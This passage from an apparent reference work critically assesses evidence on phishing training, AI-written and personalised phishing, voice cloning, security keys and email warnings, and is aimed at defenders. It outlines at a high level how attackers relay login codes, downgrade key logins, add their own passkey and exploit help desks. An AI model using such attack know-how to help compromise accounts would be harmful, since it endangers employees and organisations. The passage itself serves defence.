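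The same method also produced a result that few security specialists would accept. Multifactor login, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code, as well as a password, scored 0.85 when required for administrators' accounts and 0.84 when required for the most sensitive data. Taken literally, the extra check on administrators raises the chance of a claim by about 18%. Marsh McLennan reads the low score as no discernible effect, and notes that firms using multifactor login for administrators, sensitive data and remote access together scored 1.44. Partial use may indeed help little. But if chance or some hidden difference between firms can give a useful control a score of 0.85, it can also give a weak one a score of 1.76.

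Chance may have affected this result a good deal, because only about one firm in nine ran no tests. The report doesn't state how many firms it covered, but with 1,000 firms, the 95% interval around 1.76 would run from about 1.1 to 2.9. The company also picked its ten highest scores from a long list of questions, and some scores picked this way tend to be high by luck.

Other errors would lower the score. Some firms may have started testing after an attack, and others may have told their broker they ran tests when they didn't. So the true effect could be larger than 1.76 suggests, though the trials make that hard to believe.

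Marsh, the group's insurance broking business, published an update, *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), which ranks rehearsing for a breach fifth. The four controls above it are awareness training and phishing tests, secure computer settings, software that watches computers for attacks, and log monitoring. Some press coverage differs, such as Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025), which puts rehearsal first.

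Marsh's announcement gives no figure for training, and its figures for other controls are modest. Firms that regularly rehearsed were 13% less likely to have a serious incident, which would be a signal strength of about 1.15. Firms with phishing-resistant multifactor login were 9% less likely to have a breach than firms with weaker versions.

By 2025 most firms had most of the controls, so asking only whether a firm had a control distinguished firms less well than before. Risk & Insurance reports that 89% set a deadline for fixing critical software flaws, up from 53% in 2023. Marsh therefore looked more closely at how firms used each control. For training, up-to-date content and realistic simulations were more strongly associated with better outcomes than the number of sessions was, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025).

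Confounding is probably worse here than in the original comparison, so this is a weak reason to buy better content. Any firm can assign the same course twice a year, but keeping the material current takes a security team with time and money, and such a team will be doing other things well too. The Swiss trial that compared a lesson with a bare warning also found that the lesson's content added little. The Marsh result is a better argument against adding more sessions of an old course.

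Grimes and Kraemer of KnowBe4 also argue that almost all cyber insurance policies require training and that insurers have "done the number crunching". Insurers lose money if they back useless controls, so their opinion deserves some weight. But Marsh's specialists drew up the list of twelve controls that insurers now expect, including training, before the company compared any of them with claims. Marsh McLennan presented its 2023 analysis as the first to use data instead of the expert opinion that firms had relied on. Pain and Romanosky write that most insurers still struggle to assess cyber risk, partly because they can see little of their clients' internal security.

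### KnowBe4's breach list

In *Effective Security Awareness Training Really Does Reduce Breaches*, Grimes and Kraemer of KnowBe4 looked for the company's customers on a list of breaches they had bought from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse. The list covered more than 17,500 breaches that US organisations had announced since 2005. It included 1,189 of KnowBe4's 50,010 current US customers, or 2.4%.

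KnowBe4 compared the 2.4% of its customers on the breach list in a year with surveys in which between 20% and 69% of organisations reported a breach in a single year. Dividing the lowest survey figure by 2.4% produced its headline claim that customers are 8.3 times less likely to be on the list in any year. WaterISAC's *KnowBe4 Research Indicates Effective Security Awareness Training Reduces Likelihood of Breaches* repeated the figure for water utilities.

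The two percentages measure different things. A survey includes breaches that security managers disclose only in private, such as ransomware attacks that never reached the news, while the list contains only public announcements. If a fifth of organisations had a breach each year, independently of other years, 99% would have had at least one since 2005. The list has fewer than 900 breaches a year for the whole country, so it clearly misses nearly all of them, regardless of who trained the staff.

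A fairer comparison would use the same list of breaches for customers and non-customers, and Grimes and Kraemer give enough numbers to try it. The US has about 32 million businesses, so even if every breach on the list belonged to a different one, only about 0.05% of them would appear. KnowBe4's customers are more than 40 times as likely as the average business to be on the list. This doesn't show that training causes breaches, because most American businesses are tiny and would never announce a breach publicly, whereas organisations that buy training tend to be bigger. The result can hugely favour or count against KnowBe4 depending on which businesses its customers are compared with.

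Grimes and Kraemer tried to show that their customers were representative by calculating a margin of error of less than 1%. That calculation assumes a random sample, but these companies chose to buy training. They also applied it to the country's 33,200 businesses with more than 500 employees, although their sample of 50,010 customers was larger than that whole population.

The paper's second test compared the same customers before and after they signed up. Of the 1,189 on the list, 866 (73%) had a breach before signing up and 390 (33%) had one afterwards, with some in both groups. The paper concludes from this that breached customers were 55% less likely to suffer a breach while they were customers, though its summary gives the figure as 65%.

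The calculation doesn't adjust for the different lengths of time before and after the contract. A customer that signed up in 2020 would have about 15 years on the list before the contract and about five after it. If its risk never changed, three-quarters of its breaches would fall before the contract. In the paper, 2,553 of the 3,305 breaches (77%) did. The finding that breached customers averaged 2.95 breaches before the contract and 1.93 during it has the same problem.

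The paper doesn't give the average contract length, so readers can't calculate a yearly rate from it. If most customers had been with the company for ten years, 77% would suggest that something had improved. Even then, some firms sign up just after an unusually bad year and would probably have had fewer breaches afterward anyway. Like KnowBe4's click figures, the analysis leaves out customers that cancelled.

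Grimes and Kraemer admit much of this. They write that they cannot prove causation, that their customers probably take other steps to protect themselves, and that some firms may have become customers because of a breach. They say only an experiment with randomly chosen organisations could settle the question, and few large organisations would agree to go without training. They also acknowledge that the list covers breaches of every kind, many with no known cause. These caveats are right, but they don't support the paper's title or its statement that good training is "confirmed" to reduce the risk of breaches.

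### Surveys of firms

*The Utility of Information Security Training and Education on Cybersecurity Incidents* (2021), a study by researchers with no training product to sell, analysed data on 7,089 Korean organisations. It used Poisson regression, a standard method for counts, to relate the number of incidents at each organisation to how much time it spent on training, how many people took part and its use of outsourcing. Organisations that trained more had fewer incidents.

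This is better evidence than KnowBe4's, because it uses the same outcome for every organisation, and firms that took up training after an attack would have made training look less effective. It still can't separate the effect of training from that of the good management that usually comes with it. Poisson regression also assumes that the variance of the counts is about equal to their mean. If most organisations had no incidents and a few had dozens, the results would look more certain than they are unless the researchers corrected for this.

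Gandal, Moore and colleagues addressed the timing problem in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*. In 2020 and 2021, the Israeli government asked firms which of 20 security precautions they used and whether they had had to handle any attack, successful or not, in the past year. The law required firms to answer. In the raw data, firms with more precautions had more incidents.

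The researchers suspected that many firms had bought their protection after an attack. To account for this, they used an instrumental variable, something that affects how many precautions a firm takes but has no other link to whether the firm has an incident. Their instrument was whether a firm had fully implemented a June 2017 government security directive, which came about two years before the incidents in the survey. This limited the analysis to the 993 firms that knew of the directive.

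A simplified version of the calculation compares two groups of firms. The 384 firms that had fully implemented the directive averaged 15.8 precautions, and 42% of them had an incident. The other 609 averaged 14.7 precautions, and 49% had an incident. That is a difference of 1.1 precautions and seven percentage points, or about six points per precaution. The full analysis also adjusts for size, industry and how much a firm does online. It estimates that, for large firms that use cloud services, going from 13 precautions to 18 cuts the chance of an incident from 81% to 58%, or nearly five points per precaution.

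This is the best evidence here that spending on security prevents incidents, but it assumes the directive is linked to incidents only through that spending. Gandal and colleagues treat full implementation as a sign that a firm is vigilant, and a vigilant firm may be safer in ways the survey didn't ask about. If those other ways alone made such firms two points safer, the simplified estimate would overstate the effect of each precaution by almost two points, because the method divides a small gap in incidents by a small gap in precautions.

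The study also provides little evidence about training and draws no conclusions about any single precaution. It examined six basic measures as a group: strong passwords, software updates, two-factor login, malware detection, supported software and encryption. Phishing training was not among them. For large firms that also sell online, adopting all six cut the chance of an incident from 80% to 42%.

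Two earlier studies of US hospitals, which Gandal and colleagues review, fit the same pattern. Angst and colleagues (2017) found that hospitals that invested more in security were more likely to have had a breach. Kwon and Johnson (2014) separated investments made before a breach from those made afterwards, and found that hospitals that invested early were less likely to have a later breach. Both studies cover security investment in general, and neither estimates the effect of training.

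### The human share of breaches

People who defend training often cite the share of breaches that involve a person. The usual source is Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in the year to October 2025. It found a "human element" in 62% of them, up from 60% the year before. The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) treats that figure as a reason to train staff. Grimes and Kraemer say that 70% to 90% of malicious breaches involve social engineering, though they acknowledge that some studies put the share nearer 40%.

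Verizon's "human element" category is much broader than social engineering. According to the 2025 breakdown, which the security company DomainTools reproduces, attackers used stolen or guessed logins in 32% of breaches and deceived someone in 23%. Staff made errors in 14% and ran or opened malware in 7%. The categories overlap, so the percentages add up to more than the total. Many of these breaches have little to do with spotting a deceptive email, such as when an attacker buys a password that leaked from another website or an employee sends a file to the wrong customer. Since 2024, the category has excluded malicious insiders (SANS Institute, 2024).

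How attackers first get in is more relevant to phishing training. In Verizon's 2026 report, attackers exploited software flaws in 31% of breaches, used phishing in 16%, abused logins in 13% and used pretexting in 6%. Pretexting means using a false story to win someone's trust, often over the phone. Verizon says attackers are moving from tricking people to exploiting systems. Its numbers only partly support that, because phishing's share was also 16% the year before. Software flaws replaced abused logins as the most common way in.

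Phishing and pretexting together account for 22% of breaches, which puts a rough limit on what training could do. If successful attacks fell in proportion to clicks, the roughly 9% drop in clicks at UC San Diego Health would prevent about 2% of all breaches. At the Dutch ministry, a single fake email cut the share of staff who gave away a password by 36%, and a proportional drop in successful attacks would prevent about 8% of breaches. Quicker reporting could add to these figures, but breaches would probably fall by less than clicks because an attacker needs only one victim.

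Given these estimates, Marsh McLennan's 43% looks far too large to be the effect of phishing tests. Even training that stopped every breach that began with phishing, pretexting or an abused login would prevent only 35% of breaches. Attackers may have relied more on phishing in 2020 and 2021, and insurance claims are not the same as the breaches Verizon counts, but these differences would have to be very large to explain the gap.

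An insurer could run the missing experiment by giving training to a random half of its untrained customers and comparing the two halves' claims. With a claim rate of 9.6%, it would need about 30,000 firms in each half for a 90% chance of detecting an 8% relative fall in that rate, which is more firms in total than KnowBe4 has customers in the US. Detecting a 2% relative fall would take nearly half a million firms in each half.

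## Harder lures, AI-written messages and cloned voices

An attacker who writes a better lure can easily cancel out what training achieves. In Rozema and Davis's trial at a financial technology company, staff clicked on 7.0% of the emails that the security team had rated easy to spot, 8.7% of the medium ones and 15.0% of the hard ones. The eight-point gap between easy and hard emails is more than ten times the gap between trained and untrained staff, which was under one point, with trained staff clicking more. At UC San Diego Health, click rates varied even more between lures, from 1.8% to 30.8%. Attackers can now also use AI to write convincing messages cheaply and to copy people's voices.

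### Rating a lure

Security managers often had to defend their training budgets when click rates did not fall. Steves, Greene and Theofanos (2019) argued in *A Phish Scale* that click rates should be expected to vary with how hard the message is to recognize as phishing. Their employer, NIST, now publishes a step-by-step method for measuring that difficulty in the *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023).

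The rater first counts the visible warning signs, or cues. There are 23 kinds, including spelling errors, links that hide their real address, threats and offers that are too good to be true. Every instance counts, so five spelling mistakes are five cues.

The rater then scores how well the message fits the recipients' work, giving 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 points for each of five elements:

fit = imitates a workplace process + relevant to the recipients' work + matches current events + makes people worry about not clicking − recipients have had training or warnings about it

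The two results together give the difficulty of spotting the email.

| | Weak fit (10 or less) | Medium fit (11 to 17) | Strong fit (18 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few cues (1 to 8) | Moderately difficult | Very difficult | Very difficult |
| Some cues (9 to 14) | Moderately to least difficult | Moderately difficult | Very difficult |
| Many cues (15 or more) | Least difficult | Moderately difficult | Moderately difficult |

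Suppose the badge-renewal email that Dana clicked on comes from a domain that resembles her employer's, under a display name that hides the real address, and its link text hides the true destination. It opens with "Dear colleague", sets a deadline and has no named signer. Imitating a work process also counts as a cue, so the email has seven cues, which rates as "few".

For fit, the email might score 6 for process, 6 for relevance because everyone has a badge, 0 for current events and 6 for worry about being locked out. Dana's yearly course covers phishing but not this story, so training might score 4, which is subtracted from the rest. The total is 14, a medium fit, and the email is very difficult to spot.

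Small changes would alter that rating. Two spelling mistakes would raise the count to nine cues and make the email moderately difficult. A specific warning to staff would have the same effect, by raising the training score to 8 and lowering the fit to 10. The scale also counts the imitation of a work process twice, as a cue that makes the email easier to spot and as part of the fit, which makes it harder.

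Rozema and Davis describe their trial as the first large-scale validation of the Phish Scale, but their ratings don't follow NIST's table. They rated a fake query about company card charges as easy and a fake performance review as hard, though both had 16 cues and a strong fit. They also rated a notice about vulnerabilities as hard, although it had 18 cues and a weak fit, which NIST's table puts in the easiest category. The trial is good evidence that lures matter and that security staff have some idea which ones are dangerous, but it only weakly supports the published scale.

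Rozema and Davis also warn that an organisation with a target click rate of around 2% may reach it by sending easy lures.

### Messages written by AI

In 2023, human experts still wrote more effective phishing emails than AI. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) tested 112 people and found click rates of 19% to 28% for generic phishing emails, 30% to 44% for emails written by GPT-4, and 69% to 79% for emails that people designed using rules for exploiting mental shortcuts.

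By 2024, AI-written phishing emails seemed to have caught up with those written by human experts. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment, first reported in 2024, that divided 101 participants into four groups. The click rate was 12% for generic scam emails, 54% for emails from human experts, 54% for emails from a fully automated AI system, and 56% for emails from AI with human help. With only about 25 people in each group, though, the true rates for AI and experts could have differed by more than 20 points.

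The best evidence comes from a much larger field experiment in Germany, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026). The researchers worked with the Technical University of Braunschweig, which already ran simulated phishing, and sent each of 7,741 staff one of four types of email. AI systems wrote personalised emails using public information about each recipient. A senior researcher also wrote 100 personalised emails by hand, spending seven minutes on each.

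| Email | Delivered | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by an expert | 99 | 24.2% |

In a study by Czybik and colleagues, AI personalisation came closer to doubling the click rate than tripling it among staff with public information online. Czybik and colleagues report that the rate almost tripled, but they compare personalised emails, which all went to such staff, with generic emails, most of which went to staff about whom a web search had found nothing. Generic emails to staff with public information had a click rate of about 6%. The 10.0% click rate reported for personalised emails is a share of emails sent, while the study's other figures are shares of emails delivered.

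The effect may be larger in practice, because the university had warned staff to expect phishing tests and the researchers used small AI models that they could run themselves. Better models might come closer to the expert's 24.2%. That figure rests on 24 clicks, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 33%.

The AI emails cost about $0.03 each, or roughly $0.30 per click. If the expert's time cost $50 an hour, each click on a handwritten email would have cost about $24. This difference in cost matters most to criminals who email thousands of people. An intelligence service that wants one AI lab's model weights can afford the expert. If 20 people receive a message, the chance that at least one clicks is about 55% for the generic emails, 89% for the AI-personalised ones and over 99% for the expert's.

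The people with the most public information clicked least on the AI emails, at about 6%, compared with 12% to 13% for other recipients. Czybik and colleagues found that the more information the AI had collected about someone, the less closely its emails matched it. Researchers at AI labs often have long public records too, but this may not protect them, since more capable models may use the details better.

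Personal details help an attacker only if they are accurate. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 180 US workers about AI-written phishing emails. The emails used increasing amounts of information, from the person's workplace up to a coworker and a shared project. The share of emails people said they would click on rose from 31.9% to 43.0%. But one participant became suspicious because an email asked for lesson plans, which their job didn't involve.

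More detail also reduced reporting. People said they would report about 25% of the emails with the least detail and about 16% of those with the most. If real employees behave the same way, a well-researched message will get more clicks and give the security team less warning. But these were stated intentions, and the participants knew that every email was fake.

None of these experiments shows whether training helps against AI-written phishing. Everyone at the German university had received training materials. Czybik and colleagues suggest that staff had become better at spotting generic phishing, because click rates had fallen from 5.3% and 7.0% on earlier tests. But those tests used different emails, went to different groups of staff and had no untrained control group, so the fall could have other causes.

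### Cloned voices and video

A cloned voice can be good enough to pass for the real person. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 people with a commercial service that costs as little as $5 a month. They played pairs of recordings to 304 listeners and asked whether both came from the same person. When one recording was a clone of the other speaker's voice, listeners said yes about 80% of the time. For two different people with similar voices, the typical listener said yes 11% of the time.

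Another 300 listeners heard one recording at a time and had to say whether it was real. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, when guessing would have given 50%. Earlier studies, which used less advanced clones, had found 70% to 80% accuracy.

Those scores are too low to be useful at work, where nearly all calls are genuine. If one of 1,000 calls used a cloned voice, an employee who hung up whenever a voice seemed artificial would hang up on about 326 real callers and still miss the clone four times in ten.

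Cloned voices could be easier or harder to detect on real calls than in these recordings. The clips averaged about five seconds, and people judged longer ones more accurately. Employees may also know the colleague's voice, which the listeners did not. But the second group of listeners knew that some voices were fake, and an employee taking a call has no such warning.

Barrington and colleagues cite some studies in which people did only slightly better than chance at spotting fake videos of people talking, and a large one in which people identified fabricated political speeches at least 80% of the time. *Warning*, a paper on fake speech, points out that people judging videos of politicians can consider whether the politician would say such a thing, which may explain some of the difference. All these studies used recordings, so they don't measure how well an employee would spot a fake in a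 live video call.

Short training has done little to improve people's ability to detect AI speech. Yang, Jiang and colleagues trained 30 people to tell AI speech from human speech (*Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, 2026). The training changed their brain responses but did not make their answers more accurate. A study this small could have missed a modest improvement.

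In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, 184 people judged still images of faces. Those given a short training session scored 2.79 points higher than a control group. They got better at recognising fake faces but worse at recognising real ones, so the training seems to have partly just made them more suspicious of every face.

### Clues and habits

Phishing training often teaches people to look for mistakes in a message. A well-made AI message has few mistakes, so Rozema and Davis question whether the Phish Scale will remain useful. The survey by Francia and colleagues shows which other signs people notice. They asked participants what made the most and least convincing emails believable or suspicious, then counted how often each feature was given as a reason for suspicion.

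| Feature | Mentions that counted against the email | Can the attacker fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong channel, such as an email where people expect a call | 58 of 62 (94%) | Only by using the expected channel |
| What the message asks for | 123 of 161 (76%) | Rarely, because the attacker needs something |
| Sender | 84 of 145 (58%) | Yes, by taking over a real account |
| Writing style | 174 of 326 (53%) | Yes |
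| Urgency | 39 of 82 (48%) | Yes, by leaving it out |
| Personal details | 109 of 329 (33%) | Yes, with accurate research |

Participants saw no genuine emails, so the survey can't show how often these signs would raise false alarms. But the request and the channel are better things to teach than spelling or tone, because good writing doesn't change what a message asks for or how it arrives.

The most useful habit is to check an unusual request through a channel the attacker doesn't control. If someone with the finance director's voice asks for an urgent payment, the employee hangs up and calls the director's number from the staff directory, which the attacker's clone can't answer. Calling a number given in the message would be useless, since the attacker chose it. For the same reason, an employee who receives a link to a login page should open the site from their own bookmark.

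Calling back works best as a fixed rule for certain requests, such as payments, password resets and copies of sensitive files, because someone who calls back only when a voice sounds odd still has to detect the clone. A fixed rule also makes it less awkward to question a senior colleague. It won't stop an attacker who has taken over the director's phone, or a director who is part of the scheme. Calling back also takes time, so an employer has to keep the list of requests short.

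The case for teaching habits instead of clues rests mostly on this reasoning, because there are few direct tests. In the largest relevant trial, by Rozema and Davis, some of the trained staff also practised picking out suspicious features of emails. By a rough calculation, that practice changed the click rate by no more than about 1.3 percentage points in either direction. This is good evidence against that way of teaching clues. But the trial didn't compare clues with habits, because all the trained staff had learned to use the reporting button.

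In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, pages that urged people to report did better than pages that marked the clues in the email, but marking the clues on the fake website or login page was also associated with fewer repeat clicks. Because these results are mixed, the most direct support for teaching habits is the 2017 experiment by Jensen and colleagues, in which teaching people to pause and think worked better than teaching them rules.

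None of these studies tested calling back. An employer could test it by teaching the habit to a random half of its staff, then making simulated requests to everyone by phone and email and counting how many people in each group checked before complying. It would also need to record how often staff delayed or refused genuine requests, since a habit that blocks too much ordinary work is unlikely to last.

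## Controls that do not depend on staff judgement, with a worked comparison

Calling back protects an employer only if the employee remembers to do it. A hardware security key, a small device that plugs into a computer, protects an account even if its owner believes a phishing message, because the login will not work on a fake site. This is a form of phishing-resistant login. Ho and colleagues conclude from their trial at UC San Diego Health that an organisation with limited money would probably get more from technical protection like this than from training.

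### Why a security key fails on a fake site

Many employers protect accounts with a password and a short code from the user's phone. Suppose Dana gets a text message that links to a copy of her employer's login page.

1. Dana types her password into the fake page, and the attacker's software enters it on the real site straight away.
2. The real site asks for a code.
3. The fake page asks Dana for the code. She types it in, and the software passes it on before it expires.
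4. The real site lets the attacker in, because it can't tell that the code came through someone else.

With a security key, Dana has no code to type. Lang, Czeskis and colleagues, in *Security Keys*, describe the design that Google built and that other companies adopted. When Dana first registers her key with the login site, the device creates a pair of large numbers for that site alone. The site stores one of them, the public key. Only Dana's device can use the other, the private key, and it ties the pair to the site's web address. Each later login then works like this:

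1. The site sends Dana's browser a random number and a label that identifies her pair of keys.
2. The browser passes these to the device, along with the address of the site it is actually connected to.
3. The device checks that this address matches the one from registration. If it does, and Dana touches the button, the device uses the private key to sign the random number.
4. The site checks the signature with the public key and lets her in.

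An attacker can still copy the random number and the label from the real site to the fake one. But the browser then passes on the fake site's address, which doesn't match, so the device returns an error instead of a signature. Dana can't override this, however sure she is that the page is real. If the fake page asks her to register her key again, the device creates a new key pair that is tied to the fake address and useless on the real site.

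Lang and colleagues assumed that "most users will fall for this trick" when an attacker copies a familiar site under a similar address. Training tries to reduce how many users are fooled, but a security key greatly limits the harm even when they are. Passkeys, which usually keep the private key on a phone or laptop, rely on the same check of the address. Password managers, which Ho and colleagues also recommend, offer weaker protection. They fill in a password only on the right site, but a user can still copy it and paste it into the wrong one.

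### How keys have done against real attackers

*Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) reports how often attackers failed the extra identity checks Google required when a login looked suspicious. The researchers, from Google and New York University, studied attacks on ordinary Google accounts in early 2018. Their data cover 50,867 checks on phishers and 453 on attackers targeting particular people.

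| Extra check | Phishers stopped | Targeted attackers stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the place of the last login | 10% | – |
| Code sent by text message | 96% | 76% |
| Pressing "Yes" on the owner's phone | 99% | 90% |
| Security key | 100% | 100% |

Text-message codes work well against mass phishing, but targeted attackers got past them about a quarter of the time. The phone prompt may do better because it shows where the login is coming from. However, Google didn't assign the checks at random, so the accounts may have differed in other ways.

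The perfect score for security keys is based on very few cases. The margin of error for phishing implies only about a dozen attempts, so the true share of attackers who get through could be as high as a fifth. Security keys were used against only two of the targeted attacks. *New research* (Thomas and Moscicki, 2019), a blog post about the study, reports that no user who relied only on security keys fell for targeted phishing during Google's investigation, but it doesn't give the number of such users.

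Google's experience with its own staff covers many more people. The company told KrebsOnSecurity (2018) that it had seen no "reported or confirmed account takeovers" among more than 85,000 employees since it made security keys compulsory in early 2017. Google gave no figure for earlier years, when staff used codes, and its claim doesn't cover takeovers that nobody noticed. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that the security benefit is hard to quantify because it consists of attacks that didn't succeed. Still, attackers must have been phishing Google's staff constantly, and over a year and a half even a small failure rate would probably have produced some takeovers.

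Keys also saved staff time. In Lang and colleagues' data, employees logged in faster with keys than with codes. About 3% of code logins failed, compared with none of the key logins, and Google's support staff estimated that the switch saved them thousands of hours a year. Google gave each employee two keys on average. At the $20 KrebsOnSecurity quotes for a basic model, that is $40 a person, roughly the cost of an hour or two of staff time.

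The clearest case comes from Cloudflare, an internet company that gives every employee a security key. On 20 July 2022, according to Cloudflare (2022), at least 76 employees received text messages within a minute, all linking to a copy of the company's login page. The attacker had registered the page's address less than 40 minutes earlier, too recently for Cloudflare's monitoring to catch it. Three employees typed in their passwords, which the page sent to the attacker at once. The page would also have relayed one-time codes, but Cloudflare doesn't use them. The attacker tried the passwords but could not log in without a security key.

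The first reports from staff arrived about a minute after the texts went out. The security team confirmed two minutes later that it had blocked the address, and warned all staff six minutes after that. Few companies could respond much faster, yet the team did not reset the three stolen passwords until 48 minutes after the attack began. An attacker relaying codes would have needed less than a minute to log in. The failed logins also helped the team, because a correct password entered without a key showed whose password the attacker had.

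Twilio, another technology company, suffered a breach in a very similar attack at around the same time. The contrast is suggestive, but Cloudflare's account doesn't describe Twilio's login system. Cloudflare also sells some of the services it credits. The login records are the account's strongest evidence, because they show that login attempts with correct passwords failed for lack of a key.

### What a key does not stop

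A security key protects the login, so an attacker can look for a way around it. Once Dana has logged in, the site stores a small file called a cookie in her browser so that she doesn't have to log in again for every page. Anyone who copies the cookie may be able to use her account until the cookie expires. Lang and colleagues assume that malicious software on her computer can copy it. A site can limit the damage by asking for another touch of the key before a sensitive action, but the key has no screen to show what Dana is approving, so the software could change the action.

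A security key also does not stop a malicious file. The fake page in the Cloudflare attack would then have downloaded a program for controlling the victim's computer remotely. No employee got that far, so Cloudflare's claim that its security software would have blocked the program was never tested. Employers need up-to-date computers and good mail filters against this kind of attack, whichever login method they use. These other routes of attack may help explain why Marsh found that firms with phishing-resistant login were only 9% less likely to have a breach than firms with weaker multifactor login.

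Many organisations leave a weaker login method switched on in case someone loses a security key. *Don’t Phish-let Me Down*, from the security vendor Proofpoint, shows how an attacker could exploit this on Microsoft accounts. The attacker's server pretends to be a browser that doesn't support security keys, so the real site offers another method. The victim sees an error message and chooses a code instead. The attacker relays the code and steals the session cookie. Proofpoint had not seen criminals use this attack when it published the research in 2025. It suggested that most attackers had easier targets, since many accounts had no key.

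By August 2026 criminals were selling iAuthFlow v2, a kit costing about $10,000 that adds the attacker's own passkey to a victim's account. *The passkey the attacker added to your account* (Heaton, 2026) describes how it works. The victim logs in through a fake page that relays everything to the real site. The page then shows a "processing" message while the software opens the account settings and registers the new passkey, which took six seconds in the seller's demonstration. The attacker can still log in after the victim changes the password and, according to *New Phishing Toolkit Uses Passkeys to Maintain Access After Password Resets* (Townsend, 2026), after the security team ends all open sessions.

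The kit needs the victim to log in first with something the attacker can relay, such as a password and a code. It doesn't defeat the address check, so an account that accepts only keys should be safe from it. Abnormal Security, a security company, based its analysis on the seller's documents and videos, which show what the kit can do but not how many people have fallen for it.

Other attackers use the move to passkeys as a lure. Jadhav (2026), in *Fake passkey setup requests lead to Microsoft 365 account compromises*, reports attacks in which fake setup requests led staff to authorise the attacker's access. The attacker then registered their own login method. Antipov (2026), in *Passkey стал новой легендой для фишинга. После входа хакеры добавляют собственную MFA*, describes a version that starts with a phone call from a fake IT department and ends with the theft of Microsoft 365 data.

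A passkey login should prove that the person has the device and has unlocked it, for example with a fingerprint. Olshtein (2026) points out in *Pass the Passkey* that some sites don't check that the device was unlocked, so the login proves only that the person has it.

Attackers can also get in through the help desk, because employees lose keys and someone has to be able to register new ones. An attacker can phone, claim to be Dana and report her key lost. If the help desk believes the story, the attacker gets a working key to her account without having to fool Dana or her device.

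An employer can close most of these gaps by giving everyone a spare key, switching off the weaker logins and requiring an existing key to register a new one. Anyone who loses both keys would have to prove their identity in person or through a call back to a number the employer already holds. After any suspected break-in, the security team should also check which passkeys the account has, as Heaton advises. These rules will sometimes lock out honest people, and they still rely on the judgement of a few help-desk staff and administrators, though not of the whole workforce. An employer could train a group that small much more thoroughly, but none of the workplace trials tested this.

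### Warnings on emails

Warnings help employees when they need it but leave the decision to them. Lain and colleagues tested warnings in the same trial in which embedded training backfired. The company randomly assigned a third of the participants to see a short warning above each simulated phishing email, saying that it looked suspicious. Another third saw a detailed warning that listed reasons, such as a sender's name that didn't match the address, and the rest saw no warning. Each group received about 39,300 emails.

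| Warning | Clicks | Click rate | Entered login details or enabled a macro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,964 | 10.1% | 2,994 |
| Short | 1,427 | 3.6% | 998 |
| Detailed | 1,289 | 3.3% | 893 |

The short warning cut clicks by 6.5 percentage points (64%), nearly four times the drop from embedded training at UC San Diego Health. The detailed warning did not do significantly better. This fits the finding in *Content, Nudges and Incentives* that people benefit more from being reminded than from the reminder's content. A warning also reaches everyone before they decide whether to click.

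In practice the benefit would be smaller. The company could put a warning on every fake email because it knew they were fake, while a real mail filter has to detect suspicious messages. If the filter flagged only half of the phishing emails that reached staff, the click rate would be about 6.9% instead of 3.6%. A careful attacker will try to write emails that the filter doesn't flag. A filter that marks many harmless emails may also teach staff to ignore the warnings.

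### Training people or reducing their number

The following example is this reference's own arithmetic, using the average click rates from the trial at UC San Diego Health, 13.8% for untrained staff and 12.0% for trained staff. If each person clicks with probability *p*, and an attacker writes to *n* people, then

chance of at least one click = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

| Staff | One person | 3 people | 20 people |
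|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 13.8% | 36% | 95% |
| Trained | 12.0% | 32% | 92% |
| If training halved the click rate | 6.9% | 19% | 76% |
| Untrained, with a warning on every phishing email | 5.0% | 14% | 64% |

The third row is hypothetical, and the last applies the 64% fall from Lain and colleagues' trial to the UC San Diego Health rate.

Cutting the number of people with access reduces the chance of a click far more than training them. If three people instead of 20 can reach what the attacker wants, the chance of at least one click falls from 95% to 36% without any training. Training all 20 lowers it to 92%, about the same as removing access from three of them. Even training that halved the click rate would only match cutting access to about ten people. Limiting access to three people works only if the other 17 accounts have no route to the target, because otherwise the attacker can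 start with one of them and work inwards.

The formula assumes that people click independently, which is not quite true, because colleagues warn each other and may all receive the same lure, whether convincing or not. If the attacker picked one of the ten lures at random and sent it to all 20 people, the chance of at least one click would be about 82% for untrained staff and 76% for trained staff. With three untrained people it would be about 34%, so the conclusion holds.

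But attackers don't choose lures at random. The fake vacation policy fooled about 31% of both trained and untrained staff. If it were sent to three people, at least one would click about 67% of the time.

The example also assumes a single attempt, but Thomas and Moscicki describe hackers for hire who keep writing to the same target for more than a month. At UC San Diego Health, 56% of staff clicked at least once over eight emails. At that rate, there is a 91% chance that at least one of three people would click. A short access list therefore gives much less protection against a patient attacker, unless somebody reports an early attempt.

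Phishing-resistant login can stop a click from becoming a breach. Suppose, for illustration, that security keys and well-maintained computers stop nine out of ten clicks from giving the attacker anything. The chance that one email to 20 untrained people succeeds then falls from 95% to 24%. Training them as well would lower it to 22%, while cutting the list to three people instead would lower it to 4%.

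## Training against insiders

A security key keeps out a thief who has an employee's password, but it doesn't remove insider risk, which is the danger that someone with legitimate access causes harm through carelessness, under pressure or on purpose. Training plays a different role in each case.

| Insider | What training is supposed to do | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Careless or deceived | Teach staff to handle data safely and spot deception | Mostly clicks on simulated phishing |
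| Pressured or recruited | Teach staff to recognise an approach and disclose it | Reports of fake approaches |
| Means harm | Teach colleagues to notice and report | How often colleagues report, rarely with and without training |

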